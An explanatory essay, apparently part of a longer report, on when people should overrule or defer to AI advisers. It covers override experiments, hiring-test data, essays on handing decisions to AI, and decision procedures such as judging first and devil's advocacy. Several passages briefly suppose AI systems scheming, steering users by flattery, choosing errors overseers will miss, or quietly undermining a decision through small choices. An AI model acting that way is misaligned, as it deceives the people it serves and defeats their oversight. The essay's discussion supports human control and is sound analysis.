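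People may be able to correct few of an AI's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about science, long documents and deception. The AI got 68.9% right. On only 8.9% of questions, the AI was wrong and most of the people who answered were right, so overruling it at exactly the right times would have added 8.9 percentage points to its accuracy. Using each side's confidence to choose between the human and AI answers added 0.4 points. For the questions the AI was least sure of, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, but mainly because they adopted more of its right answers. They did not become significantly better at catching its errors.

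In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and two AI systems got 81.7% of quiz questions right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on the team and just over a third for people alone. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so people can improve on the AI's accuracy without overruling it often.

People might also get better at this with practice. In the typical experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, participants did only one session and never learned whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both,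 the pair did better by 0.30, but there were so few of these studies that the true effect could be zero. No study in the review had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

These experiments used low-stakes tasks with known answers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied overrides in real hiring decisions in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015). Fifteen companies introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm, much simpler than a modern AI adviser, rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

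After a company introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because the companies paid for weeks of training, and half of all workers who left did so within 99 days. The researchers looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers and counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, who left 6–7% sooner for each standard deviation by which the manager's exception rate was higher. If managers had made exceptions only when they learned something in an interview that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

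Companies sometimes hired the passed-over applicants a month or more later, which let the researchers see part of the harm done by a needless override. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also seemed to stay longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that difference was small and uncertain. Managers didn't appear to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for more skilled workers, because overrides didn't raise output per hour in the companies that measured it.

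The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been managers who hired a yellow applicant after all the green applicants had turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where that was less likely. Their comparison was between managers who overrode often and managers who overrode less, so it doesn't show that the best number of overrides is zero. Some managers may have had good private information, which a company would lose by banning exceptions.

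The 6–7% figure is not a safe guide to a chief executive's decisions. Call-centre job applicants come in thousands of similar cases, which is ideal for a statistical test, while a chief executive may know a great deal about a rival company that no test could measure. But she also waits much longer to see results than the hiring managers did, and even with faster feedback, their overrides did harm on average.

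### The case for handing decisions over

If AI advisers keep improving, removing the human veto will eventually be the better choice on accuracy alone. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, makes a similar argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. On this view, the AI will then usually be right when it disagrees with a human, so letting the human veto its decisions would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

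Bentham's Bulldog accepts in the essay that humans should decide in consultation with AI for a while. In chess, a human working with a computer could once beat a stronger computer. That period ended, and Bentham's Bulldog expects the same to happen with high-stakes decisions.

The essay also argues that people will reject the AI's advice where they most need it. They readily correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors that remain are the ones they are attached to. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of wild animal suffering, which most people would probably continue to ignore whatever an AI told them. Similarly, if the AI advised the pump maker to replace its chief executive, or to compensate customers for a defect nobody else had noticed, she would be tempted to veto the advice, even though these are the decisions on which she is least impartial.

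Bentham's Bulldog would give AIs the final say only if there were strong evidence that they weren't secretly pursuing aims of their own. They should also have stable preferences, be good at moral philosophy, and remain willing to revise their values. They should first have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company, so on this view chief executives would lose the final say well before presidents did.

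Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) approaches deference differently, by considering whether AIs could manage the risks from AI itself, including the design of their successors. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. Greenblatt and Stastny, who wrote the essay, think that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible, and that deferring in a rush would be extremely dangerous. They would much rather gain more time.

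They set these conditions:

- The AIs must not be scheming, meaning that they must not be secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They must apply good judgment to work that nobody can easily check, such as strategy, and do so over the equivalent of years of work.
- They must accept correction and shutdown through an official channel.
- They should be about as capable as the best human experts at the work in question.

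The two essays disagree about how capable the AI should be. Bentham's Bulldog would wait for "immense cognitive superiority" before handing over most decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because they expect weaker AIs to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. If they are right, by the time an AI is so good that a human veto looks absurd, nobody will be able to tell whether it is safe to trust.

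### What the chess comparison leaves out

The beginner has no reason to overrule Carlsen, because they both want to win and the rules define winning. But if Carlsen were playing on behalf of someone who wanted a quick draw so that she could catch a flight, she could reasonably reject his best move, however badly she plays. The pump maker's chief executive is in the same position when the AI recommends closing the plant that the founder promised to keep open. Accuracy in the formula depends on the standard used, and her veto lets her insist on which standard applies.

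Bentham's Bulldog replies that you have a reason not to drink something poisoned even if you don't know about the poison, because you wouldn't want to drink it if you knew more. Likewise, if a wiser version of the chief executive would close the plant, she has a reason to close it now. The comparison works well when the AI knows a fact that she doesn't, but less well when she knows all the facts and still thinks the promise should count. She would then have to trust that more reflection would lead her to the AI's view, and she can't check this against its record on acquisitions.

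She could also be wrong about the promise, or be defending it because the plant is near her house. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had a veto too, and some may have used it to hire people they simply liked. These risks are a good reason to limit whose values a veto can protect. A board could let her reject a purchase because it breaks a commitment the company has made, but require her to name the commitment. The risks are a weaker reason to give the decision to the AI, because somebody still has to choose its aims.

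A veto might also be the last protection against an AI whose aims are wrong. Even with an AI that is right 99% of the time, the veto is worthwhile if following bad advice does more than 14 times as much harm as a needless override, as a disaster easily could, provided that she still rejects 60% of the wrong advice when her initial judgment was right. But an AI that wanted to mislead her would choose the errors she was least likely to notice, so that rate may not hold.

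*Accountability* is harder to replace with accuracy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that good decisions matter more than who makes them, and that citizens already hand most decisions to elected representatives. However, representatives can be voted out and made to explain their decisions. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, proposing that an early handover should be reversible through a legal process. The chief executive could similarly give up her veto over individual purchases while the board kept the power to take the whole task back from the AI. This would avoid most needless overrides, but the board would have to notice problems from results that may take five years to arrive.

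Greenblatt and Stastny's plan leaves humans in control of decisions about long-run values, such as how people should govern the Earth, while AIs manage risks. They also describe partial deference, in which people trust the AI fully with some tasks and not with others. The pump maker could let the AI choose suppliers and office leases, where mistakes do little damage and the AI has a long record, but keep a veto over acquisitions and plant closures.

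A series of small decisions can settle a large one. An AI that controls maintenance budgets and orders could send each new contract to a cheaper factory instead of the company's old plant, with a good reason every time. After three years, the old plant would have outdated machines and few customers. The chief executive could still veto its closure, but by then keeping it open might ruin the company.

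## Judging before seeing the advice

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the pump maker's chief executive writes down her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation. In practice she would probably read the recommendation first. If the AI forecasts that the rival's sales will grow 8% a year and she then settles on 7.5%, other people can't tell whether she estimated the growth herself or slightly lowered the AI's number, and she may not know either.

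Judging first matters because a decision-maker's agreement with the AI is evidence only if she reached her view separately. Suppose she and the AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 decisions, they agree on 680 and are both right on 640 of those, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If she instead reads the recommendation first and adopts it, they agree on all 1,000 but the answer is right only 80% of the time, and someone who sees only her signature can't tell which way she decided.

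### Writing down a first judgment

The simplest protection is for a decision-maker to study the evidence and record her choice and her confidence in it before reading the AI's advice. She can still change her mind, but she and the board can then see from the record that she did, and what she would have decided alone.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a format for recording more than a bare "yes" when people share decisions with AI agents. It lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the confidence, and a "falsifier", meaning whatever would overturn the choice. The chief executive might write that she would pay up to $350 million, that she is 65% confident because the two companies' service contracts fit together, and that she would drop the deal if the rival's largest customer refused to commit for two years. When the AI's paper arrives, she knows to look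 first for information about that customer. Lumbroso illustrates the format with cases, mostly from his own projects, but does not test it in an experiment.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save. If an AI has screened 200 companies, a decision-maker can't judge each one herself, so judging first protects only her choice among the companies the AI passes on to her. She also has to base that judgment on the original files, not on the AI's summary.

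She may also become attached to what she wrote. The doctors in the previous section recorded a diagnosis first and often kept a wrong one, whereas Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers recorded nothing first and usually followed the AI's wrong answers. Writing down a view may turn overreliance into underreliance, but doctors reading scans differ from students solving puzzles in too many other ways for this comparison to show it.

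### Making people stop and think

Making a judgment before seeing the advice is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes the person think. Doctors already used steps like this, such as a checklist or a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

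Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to do one of these things first:

- make their own choice, which they could then update
- click a button to ask for the suggestion
- wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image

When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw its suggestion immediately did so 8% of the time, and those with a forcing step 27%. The forcing step therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

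Overall accuracy was nearly the same with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%). Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. They followed less bad advice but apparently also less good advice. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the study gives no evidence that making a first judgment works better than waiting half a minute.

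Participants rated the versions with forcing as more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that lets its executives pick the version they like best may therefore end up with the one that is least effective at protecting them from the system's mistakes.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans for writing tasks. Asking people to identify the assumptions behind the plan reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a key step changed worked less well, although participants found that question more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking about assumptions alone.

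Another approach is to show only part of the AI's explanation, so people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people who saw partial explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but those who saw full explanations followed the fewest.

Forcing may work less well in a long conversation, which is how Kim used ChatGPT in the Krafton case. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. People without protection went along with the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning that appeared at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7%. But when people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so they could have missed a small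 benefit. They suggest that writing the reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

*Who Does What?* adds that forcing may even worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions doctors who become tired of alerts. If a company wants to add a forcing step, one good question about the AI's assumptions seems likely to work better than a long form.

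### When the AI gives no advice

A company can also have the AI withhold its advice when the AI is unsure. The developer sets a rule for when to do this, and the company explains the rule to the principal. In a doubtful case, she sees a message that no advice is available and has to decide without it. As in the model by Athey and colleagues, she learns from the message when she needs to work harder.

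Withholding doubtful advice from a decision-maker improves her decision only if she does better without it. She might not, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Their 455 participants each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and recorded a choice each time before the AI responded. One group received no advice on two of the first six decisions, while the other received it on all six. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice.

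Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, 38.2% switched if they had always received advice and 53.3% if the AI had sometimes given none. Among the others, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These high rates also show that people who record a first judgment don't always keep it.

The silences seem to have stopped the confident participants from tiring of the AI. Among those who always received advice, the share who accepted the AI's better choice after making a poor one fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later, even though the AI never gave them bad advice. Among those whose AI was occasionally silent, acceptance held up, and they also reported less mental effort. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how accurate they were. A chief executive who is sure of her own judgment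 might therefore be more receptive to an AI that advises her less often.

However, the AI was silent at random and its advice was always good, so the experiment shows how people react to silence but not whether an AI that stays silent when unsure prevents mistakes. If the AI were confidently wrong, a chief executive who was more receptive to its advice would be worse off.

The design takes almost no time, but it may frustrate a principal who gets no answer when she most wants one. When advising on an acquisition, the AI could withhold individual claims instead of the whole recommendation. It might estimate the value of the rival's factories but report that it cannot say whether the largest customer will stay.

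### Letting a second person settle disagreements

With all these designs, the principal still has to judge the AI's advice, which people do badly. Berger and colleagues tested a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

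They compared this with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets described earlier, which also cover tasks such as judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the tree by taking judgments that people had already made without AI, pairing them in every possible way and working out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In four of the ten, the difference could have been due to chance.

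The tree also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who saw the AI's explanations as well as its advice. It did worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person's opinion added little.

The gain came from correct advice that people would otherwise have rejected. When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who received the advice themselves changed their minds only 34% of the time. But when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice themselves. The tree therefore lets more of the AI's errors through, but it did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

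This is a serious drawback if the AI's errors do a lot of harm. By a rough calculation from these rates, the tree loses its advantage once following wrong advice does nearly twice as much harm as rejecting right advice. In the earlier acquisition example, a bad purchase did five times as much harm as a missed good one.

Two worked cases show when the tree can beat the AI alone. Assume that all errors are independent.

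In the first case, the two people and the AI are each right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, the first person and the AI are both right on 640 and both wrong on 40. They disagree on the other 320, and the second person gets 80% of those right, which is 256. That makes 896 correct decisions, or 89.6%, compared with 80% for any of them alone.

Now suppose the people are right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. The first person and the AI are both right on 665 decisions and both wrong on 15. They again disagree on 320, and the second person gets 70% of those right, which is 224. The total is 889, or 88.9%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. The AI was right in 285 of the 320 disagreements, or 89%, so the company would have done better to accept its answer than to ask a second person.

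With people who are right 70% of the time, the tree stops beating the AI once the AI is right about 84% of the time. With people who are right 80% of the time, this happens at about 94%.

Shared errors reduce these figures. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give formulas for this that use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected from their accuracy alone, and 1 when they always agree. If two people are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently, their kappa would be 0.5. The table applies the formulas to both cases.

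| Accuracy of people and AI | All errors independent | The two people share errors (kappa 0.5) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 80%, AI 80% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| People 70%, AI 95% | 88.9% | 79.5% | 95% |

If the AI shares the first person's errors to the same degree in the 80% case, accuracy falls further, to 82.4%. The first person and the AI are then both wrong on 120 decisions instead of 40, and the tree approves all 120 without further review. Disagreements also halve, from 320 to 160, which might lead a company to think its people and its AI were both doing well. A second AI could settle disagreements more cheaply, but it may share the first one's errors.

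On all six datasets in the same paper, the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone.

The main drawback is that this takes up a second person's time. Disagreements arise in 32% of decisions in both worked cases with independent errors, and arose in 20–49% of real decisions in the ten datasets. The most capable person should therefore go second, so that she handles only the disputed cases. Berger and colleagues found that even the best performers did 5.6 points better than with AI advice when another strong performer broke their ties, but 2.9 points worse when a weak one did.

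A reanalysis of old judgments can't show whether people would accept the arrangement. A chief executive may resent an outsider's casting vote, and she would still have to answer for the result. She could avoid both problems by having her finance director and the AI judge first, then deciding herself without seeing either answer.

### One large decision with no known answer

A board considering a $400 million purchase has only one case, unlike a hospital that reads thousands of scans, and it may never learn the right answer. It doesn't know whether its directors are right 70% or 80% of the time on such questions, or how good the AI is, so it can't tell which of the worked cases it resembles. But the directors can still judge the purchase before they see the AI's advice.

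Before seeing the AI's advice, the board should agree on the options, including a lower bid and no deal, and on any commitments it wants to keep, such as the founder's promise about the plant. Each director then studies a short file that staff have compiled from the original documents, and privately sends the company secretary a first judgment, which should state the highest price the director would pay, the assumption that matters most, and what would change the director's mind. This might take each director two hours, which is little for a decision of this size. The experiments above show that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI in short tasks with a few fixed answers, but none tested open-ended strategic choices.

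The secretary should also keep the directors' judgments from the AI, which could otherwise build its case around what they already believe. Directors should not consult the same AI while they form their views. The company can tell the AI to mark the questions it can't answer, but the AI's silences in Wolczynski and colleagues' study were random, so the study doesn't show whether this would lead to better decisions.

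The secretary then presents the directors' judgments and the AI's recommendation together. The board should compare the assumptions behind them as well as the verdicts. Suppose nine of the twelve directors and the AI all favour buying, and all expect the largest customer to stay because the seller promised it in a presentation. They are relying on the same source, so their agreement adds little evidence in favour of buying.

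In the tree, a case is closed once the judgments agree, which saves time when there are thousands of scans to read. A board making one large decision doesn't need to save that time, so it can ask an outsider with different knowledge, perhaps a retired executive from one of the rival's customers, to judge the same file even if everyone agrees. An unexpected "no" from the outsider couldn't change the result of a majority vote, but it would be a good reason for the board to reopen the files.

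This differs from what Berger and colleagues tested, because in the tree the second person's answer is final, while here the board weighs it as one more opinion. The people in their data also didn't know they were settling a dispute, but an outsider whom a board calls in before a large purchase might well guess it.

After the discussion, each director votes and writes down the reason for any change from their first judgment. None of these experiments tested this step either, but it takes little time. If eight directors have moved towards the AI's recommendation and none of them can name a fact that persuaded them, the chair should probably postpone the decision.

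## Groupthink, devil's advocates and real dissenters

If all twelve of the pump maker's directors write in their first judgments that they would buy the rival, the chair knows that they agree but not why. They may all have recognised a good deal, made the same mistake, or written what they thought the chief executive wanted to read. Psychologists have studied this kind of agreement for more than fifty years, and have tested whether a leader can get the benefits of disagreement by telling someone to disagree.

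### Janis and the two Cuban crises

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and an unusually able group of advisers had approved the plan, and Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, wondered how they could have been taken in by it. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, he suggested in a seminar that the White House group might have behaved like the ordinary citizens in his research groups, who often sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity.

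Janis called this *groupthink*. In his theory, it happens when a close group wants unanimity so much that its members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the theory as a chain of causes. The group must be fairly cohesive, but cohesion alone isn't enough. Groupthink becomes likely if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has members with similar backgrounds and beliefs, lacks a methodical procedure, or has a leader who pushes a favourite option. Stress makes it more likely still, especially after a recent failure or when nobody expects to find a better answer than the leader's.

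Members then show the symptoms of groupthink. They feel that they can't fail and that their cause is plainly right. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group. Before the Bay of Pigs, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, opposed the invasion in private memos but said little against it in meetings. The president's brother Robert told him not to push the point because the president had made up his mind. In Janis's terms, Schlesinger censored himself and Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard.

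A group affected by groupthink considers few options, ignores the risks of the one it has chosen, doesn't reconsider those it rejected, and makes no plan for failure. This makes a bad outcome more likely.

Janis's main example of a group that avoided groupthink was Kennedy and his advisers in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely. The advisers heard from outside experts and split into smaller groups, which worked out rival plans and criticised each other's. They settled on a naval blockade instead of an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Kennedy and most of the same advisers had also been involved in the Bay of Pigs decision, so Janis concluded that the procedure explained much of the difference between the two outcomes.

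Most of Janis's remedies resemble what Kennedy did in 1962. Janis advised leaders to ask for doubts and keep quiet about their own preference at the start. He also recommended that members discuss the question with trusted people outside the group and report back, and that invited experts challenge the members' views. After a first agreement, the group would hold a "second-chance" meeting to reconsider it.

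Two crises are little evidence for a theory, and Kennedy had another year and a half of experience by the second one. The missile crisis also involved some groupthink, according to a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley that Esser (1998) describes in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. McCauley divided the crisis into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, which he counted as groupthink, and only then considered carefully which response to choose. A board can do the same if it assumes within minutes that it will buy a rival and then debates the price for weeks.

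McCauley also distinguished group members who came to believe in the group's choice from those who only went along with it in public. He found public compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. In such cases, it would help a leader to collect judgments privately before any discussion, because an adviser like Schlesinger could record his objection before anyone pressured him. In the other four, the members had persuaded themselves that the choice was right, so a secret ballot would only have confirmed that they agreed.

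### What later tests support

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the most ambitious test on historical cases, covering ten decisions. They used historians' accounts to score how each group had worked, then compared the scores with ideal types of good and bad process. According to Esser, they confirmed how Janis had classified his seven original cases. They also found that, as Janis had proposed, faults in a group's structure and procedure led to agreement-seeking, which led to the symptoms of groupthink and then to poor decision-making. Cohesion and stress, however, had little or no effect. A failed decision isn't proof of groupthink, since two failures in which Janis had suspected it, including the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, did not fit the pattern.

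In another study, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth looked for seven defects in how American presidents and their advisers made decisions during 19 international crises. Decisions with more defects tended to turn out worse for American interests. But historians usually know how a crisis ended before they describe the meetings, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad result infer a bad process. Declassified documents and memoirs have since cast doubt on parts of Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

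Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set up the process themselves. In 1977 Matie Flowers trained some student leaders to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision, and others to stay open. Groups with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Cohesion, which she measured by whether members already knew one another, made no difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives. Contrary to the theory, members of the less cohesive groups held back more information, perhaps because people are more careful among strangers. Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, found that moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions and highly cohesive groups without a proper procedure made the worst, but only after redrawing their categories of cohesion.

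Aldag and Fuller concluded that there was little support for groupthink theory as a whole, which no study had tested in full. The best-supported part was the harm done by a leader who promotes his own view. They warned that this is nearly true by definition, since a leader who discourages exploration will get less of it. The experiments had also used only students working on hypothetical or simulated problems. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

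A chief executive applying this research should therefore worry less about whether her team is friendly and more about what she does in the meeting. In an old experiment by Norman Maier and Allen Solem, when only one member of a group knew the right answer, 76% of groups reached it if the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, compared with 36% if the leader was inactive.

That result comes from Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2014), in *Tell It Like It Is*, who wanted to know how common groupthink is outside foreign policy. They interviewed 20 heads of American federal agencies and similar organisations for more than three hours each on average. Experts had nominated ten of the 20 as outstanding, and the researchers chose the other ten at random. The researchers expected the outstanding executives to consult more widely and be more open to dissent.

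Both groups said they did these things. On average, an executive named about five kinds of source, and subordinates made up only 27% of all sources named. Everyone could describe a way of drawing out different opinions, most often by asking people lower down the organisation. Others questioned whoever had stayed silent, held back their own view, or offered a last chance to object. One sometimes took a secret vote that only he saw. Another was pleased that nobody had opposed him in a meeting, until a colleague explained that people there kept quiet when they disagreed.

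The clearest difference was in decisiveness. Seven of the outstanding executives stressed its importance, compared with one of the others, and Kelman and colleagues suggest that government may suffer from "paralysis by analysis" as much as from groupthink. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers noticed the pattern during the interviews instead of predicting it, so it is more likely to be due to chance. They also didn't observe the executives making decisions, and people like to describe themselves as open-minded.

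Groups can fail to correct their members' biases even without pressure to conform. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that can push countries towards conflict. These included *reactive devaluation*, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, and the tendency to take bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals. Neither putting one person in charge nor giving everyone an equal say reduced the biases much. Diverse groups did no better than similar ones, and their members were slightly more likely to fall out.

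Janis's remedies help when someone in the room has an unspoken doubt. If everyone has the same bias, nobody has a doubt to suppress. Directors who have all read the same AI-written paper may share a bias.

### Groups that can't agree

A leader can also face too much disagreement. Mintz and Wayne (2016), in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, use the word *polythink* for a group whose members hold so many conflicting views that they can't agree on what the problem is or how to solve it. They place polythink and groupthink at opposite ends of a scale, with good decision-making usually near the middle.

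Members of a divided group are more likely to quarrel and to leak information that hurts their rivals. They also frame the same facts in opposite ways. In the 2012 debate over arming Syrian rebels, some American officials stressed that the weapons might reach extremists, while others stressed what extremists might do if the United States stayed out. Such a group may do nothing or keep an old policy because its members can't agree on a new one.

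It may also choose whatever offends the fewest people. President Obama had promised to withdraw American troops from Iraq in 16 months, and some commanders wanted 23. He chose 19. Mintz and Wayne present this as a compromise between viewpoints instead of a choice on the merits, though 19 months could also have been sensible. Some compromises are clearly worse than either original position. If half the pump maker's board wants to pay $400 million for the rival and half wants no deal, a bid of $200 million would take months of work and have no chance of success.

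A deeply divided group can end up considering as few options as a united one. The leader drops some options to keep the argument manageable, then refuses to reopen a question that took weeks to settle. This makes polythink hard to diagnose from the final decision alone. Like Janis's theory, it also draws much of its evidence from cases chosen and interpreted in hindsight. But it identifies a real drawback of dissent that anyone recommending more of it should take into account.

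### Ways to organise disagreement

*Devil's advocacy* is the best-known way to create disagreement on purpose. The Catholic Church gave the practice its name in 1587, when it began having an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. In a company, the chief executive might ask her head of operations to argue that buying a rival is a mistake. He has to find faults in the proposal but doesn't have to suggest an alternative.

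*Dialectical inquiry* also requires a full counter-plan. One team identifies the assumptions behind the purchase, for example that the rival's largest customer will stay and its factories will need little repair. A second team works out the best plan if the opposite is true, perhaps spending the money on the pump maker's own service centres. The two teams then debate in front of the board. This takes more work, but it lets the board compare the purchase with something other than doing nothing.

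Alexander George proposed *multiple advocacy* in 1972, in which leaders use the disagreements that already exist in a large organisation instead of inventing them. The advisers on each side need comparable information, staff, standing and skill in argument, or the stronger side will win. The leader has to take part, and there must be enough time for debate. A neutral "custodian" oversees the process, helps the weaker side, and brings in views that nobody has presented. At the pump maker, the company secretary could act as custodian by giving a sceptical finance director two analysts and the same access to the AI as the acquisition team.

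George's method might have helped before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it demands a lot of the leader, who must keep the debate fair and then end it. Otherwise a well-organised debate can turn into polythink. The method also doesn't help an organisation in which everyone already agrees.

### The evidence for assigned critics

Much of the early research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry compared them with the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers work from an analysis and a proposal by staff experts. Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, asked people to produce strategies for a company described in a case study. Some received only the experts' material, while others also received a devil's advocate's critique or a counter-plan. Those with only the experts' material were in much the same position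 as a chief executive who has a polished AI recommendation and no critique or alternative to compare it with.

Experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry gave results inconsistent enough that researchers disputed what they meant. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same experiments. Later summaries have been more favourable. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both techniques better than approaches that relied on experts and avoided conflict.

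The experiment closest to a real management team is reported in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989). Rapidly promoted middle managers did strategic planning exercises in groups that used devil's advocacy, used dialectical inquiry, or talked until they reached a consensus. Both kinds of organised conflict led to significantly better decisions than consensus did, with no difference between the two. Managers in the conflict groups also said they had re-examined their own assumptions more than those in the consensus groups did.

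However, members of the conflict groups were less willing to accept their group's decision, which is a serious problem if the same managers then have to carry it out. But as managers gained experience with their method, they decided better and faster and reacted to the process more favourably. A company that first uses a devil's advocate on a $400 million purchase may therefore get the resentment without the full benefit, so it could practise on smaller decisions beforehand.

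Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation for the better decisions. Groups that used either method made significantly better recommendations than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Talking until everyone agreed apparently added little to what a typical member already knew.

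*Uncovering hidden profiles* found a similar trade-off in groups whose members each held different pieces of the relevant information. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the question freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make even the best choice harder to carry out.

Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from half a century and found that experiments tend to favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organisations support dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared the two techniques in 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took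 longer to finish their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business simulation with students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies better placed for the long term, and participants liked it more.

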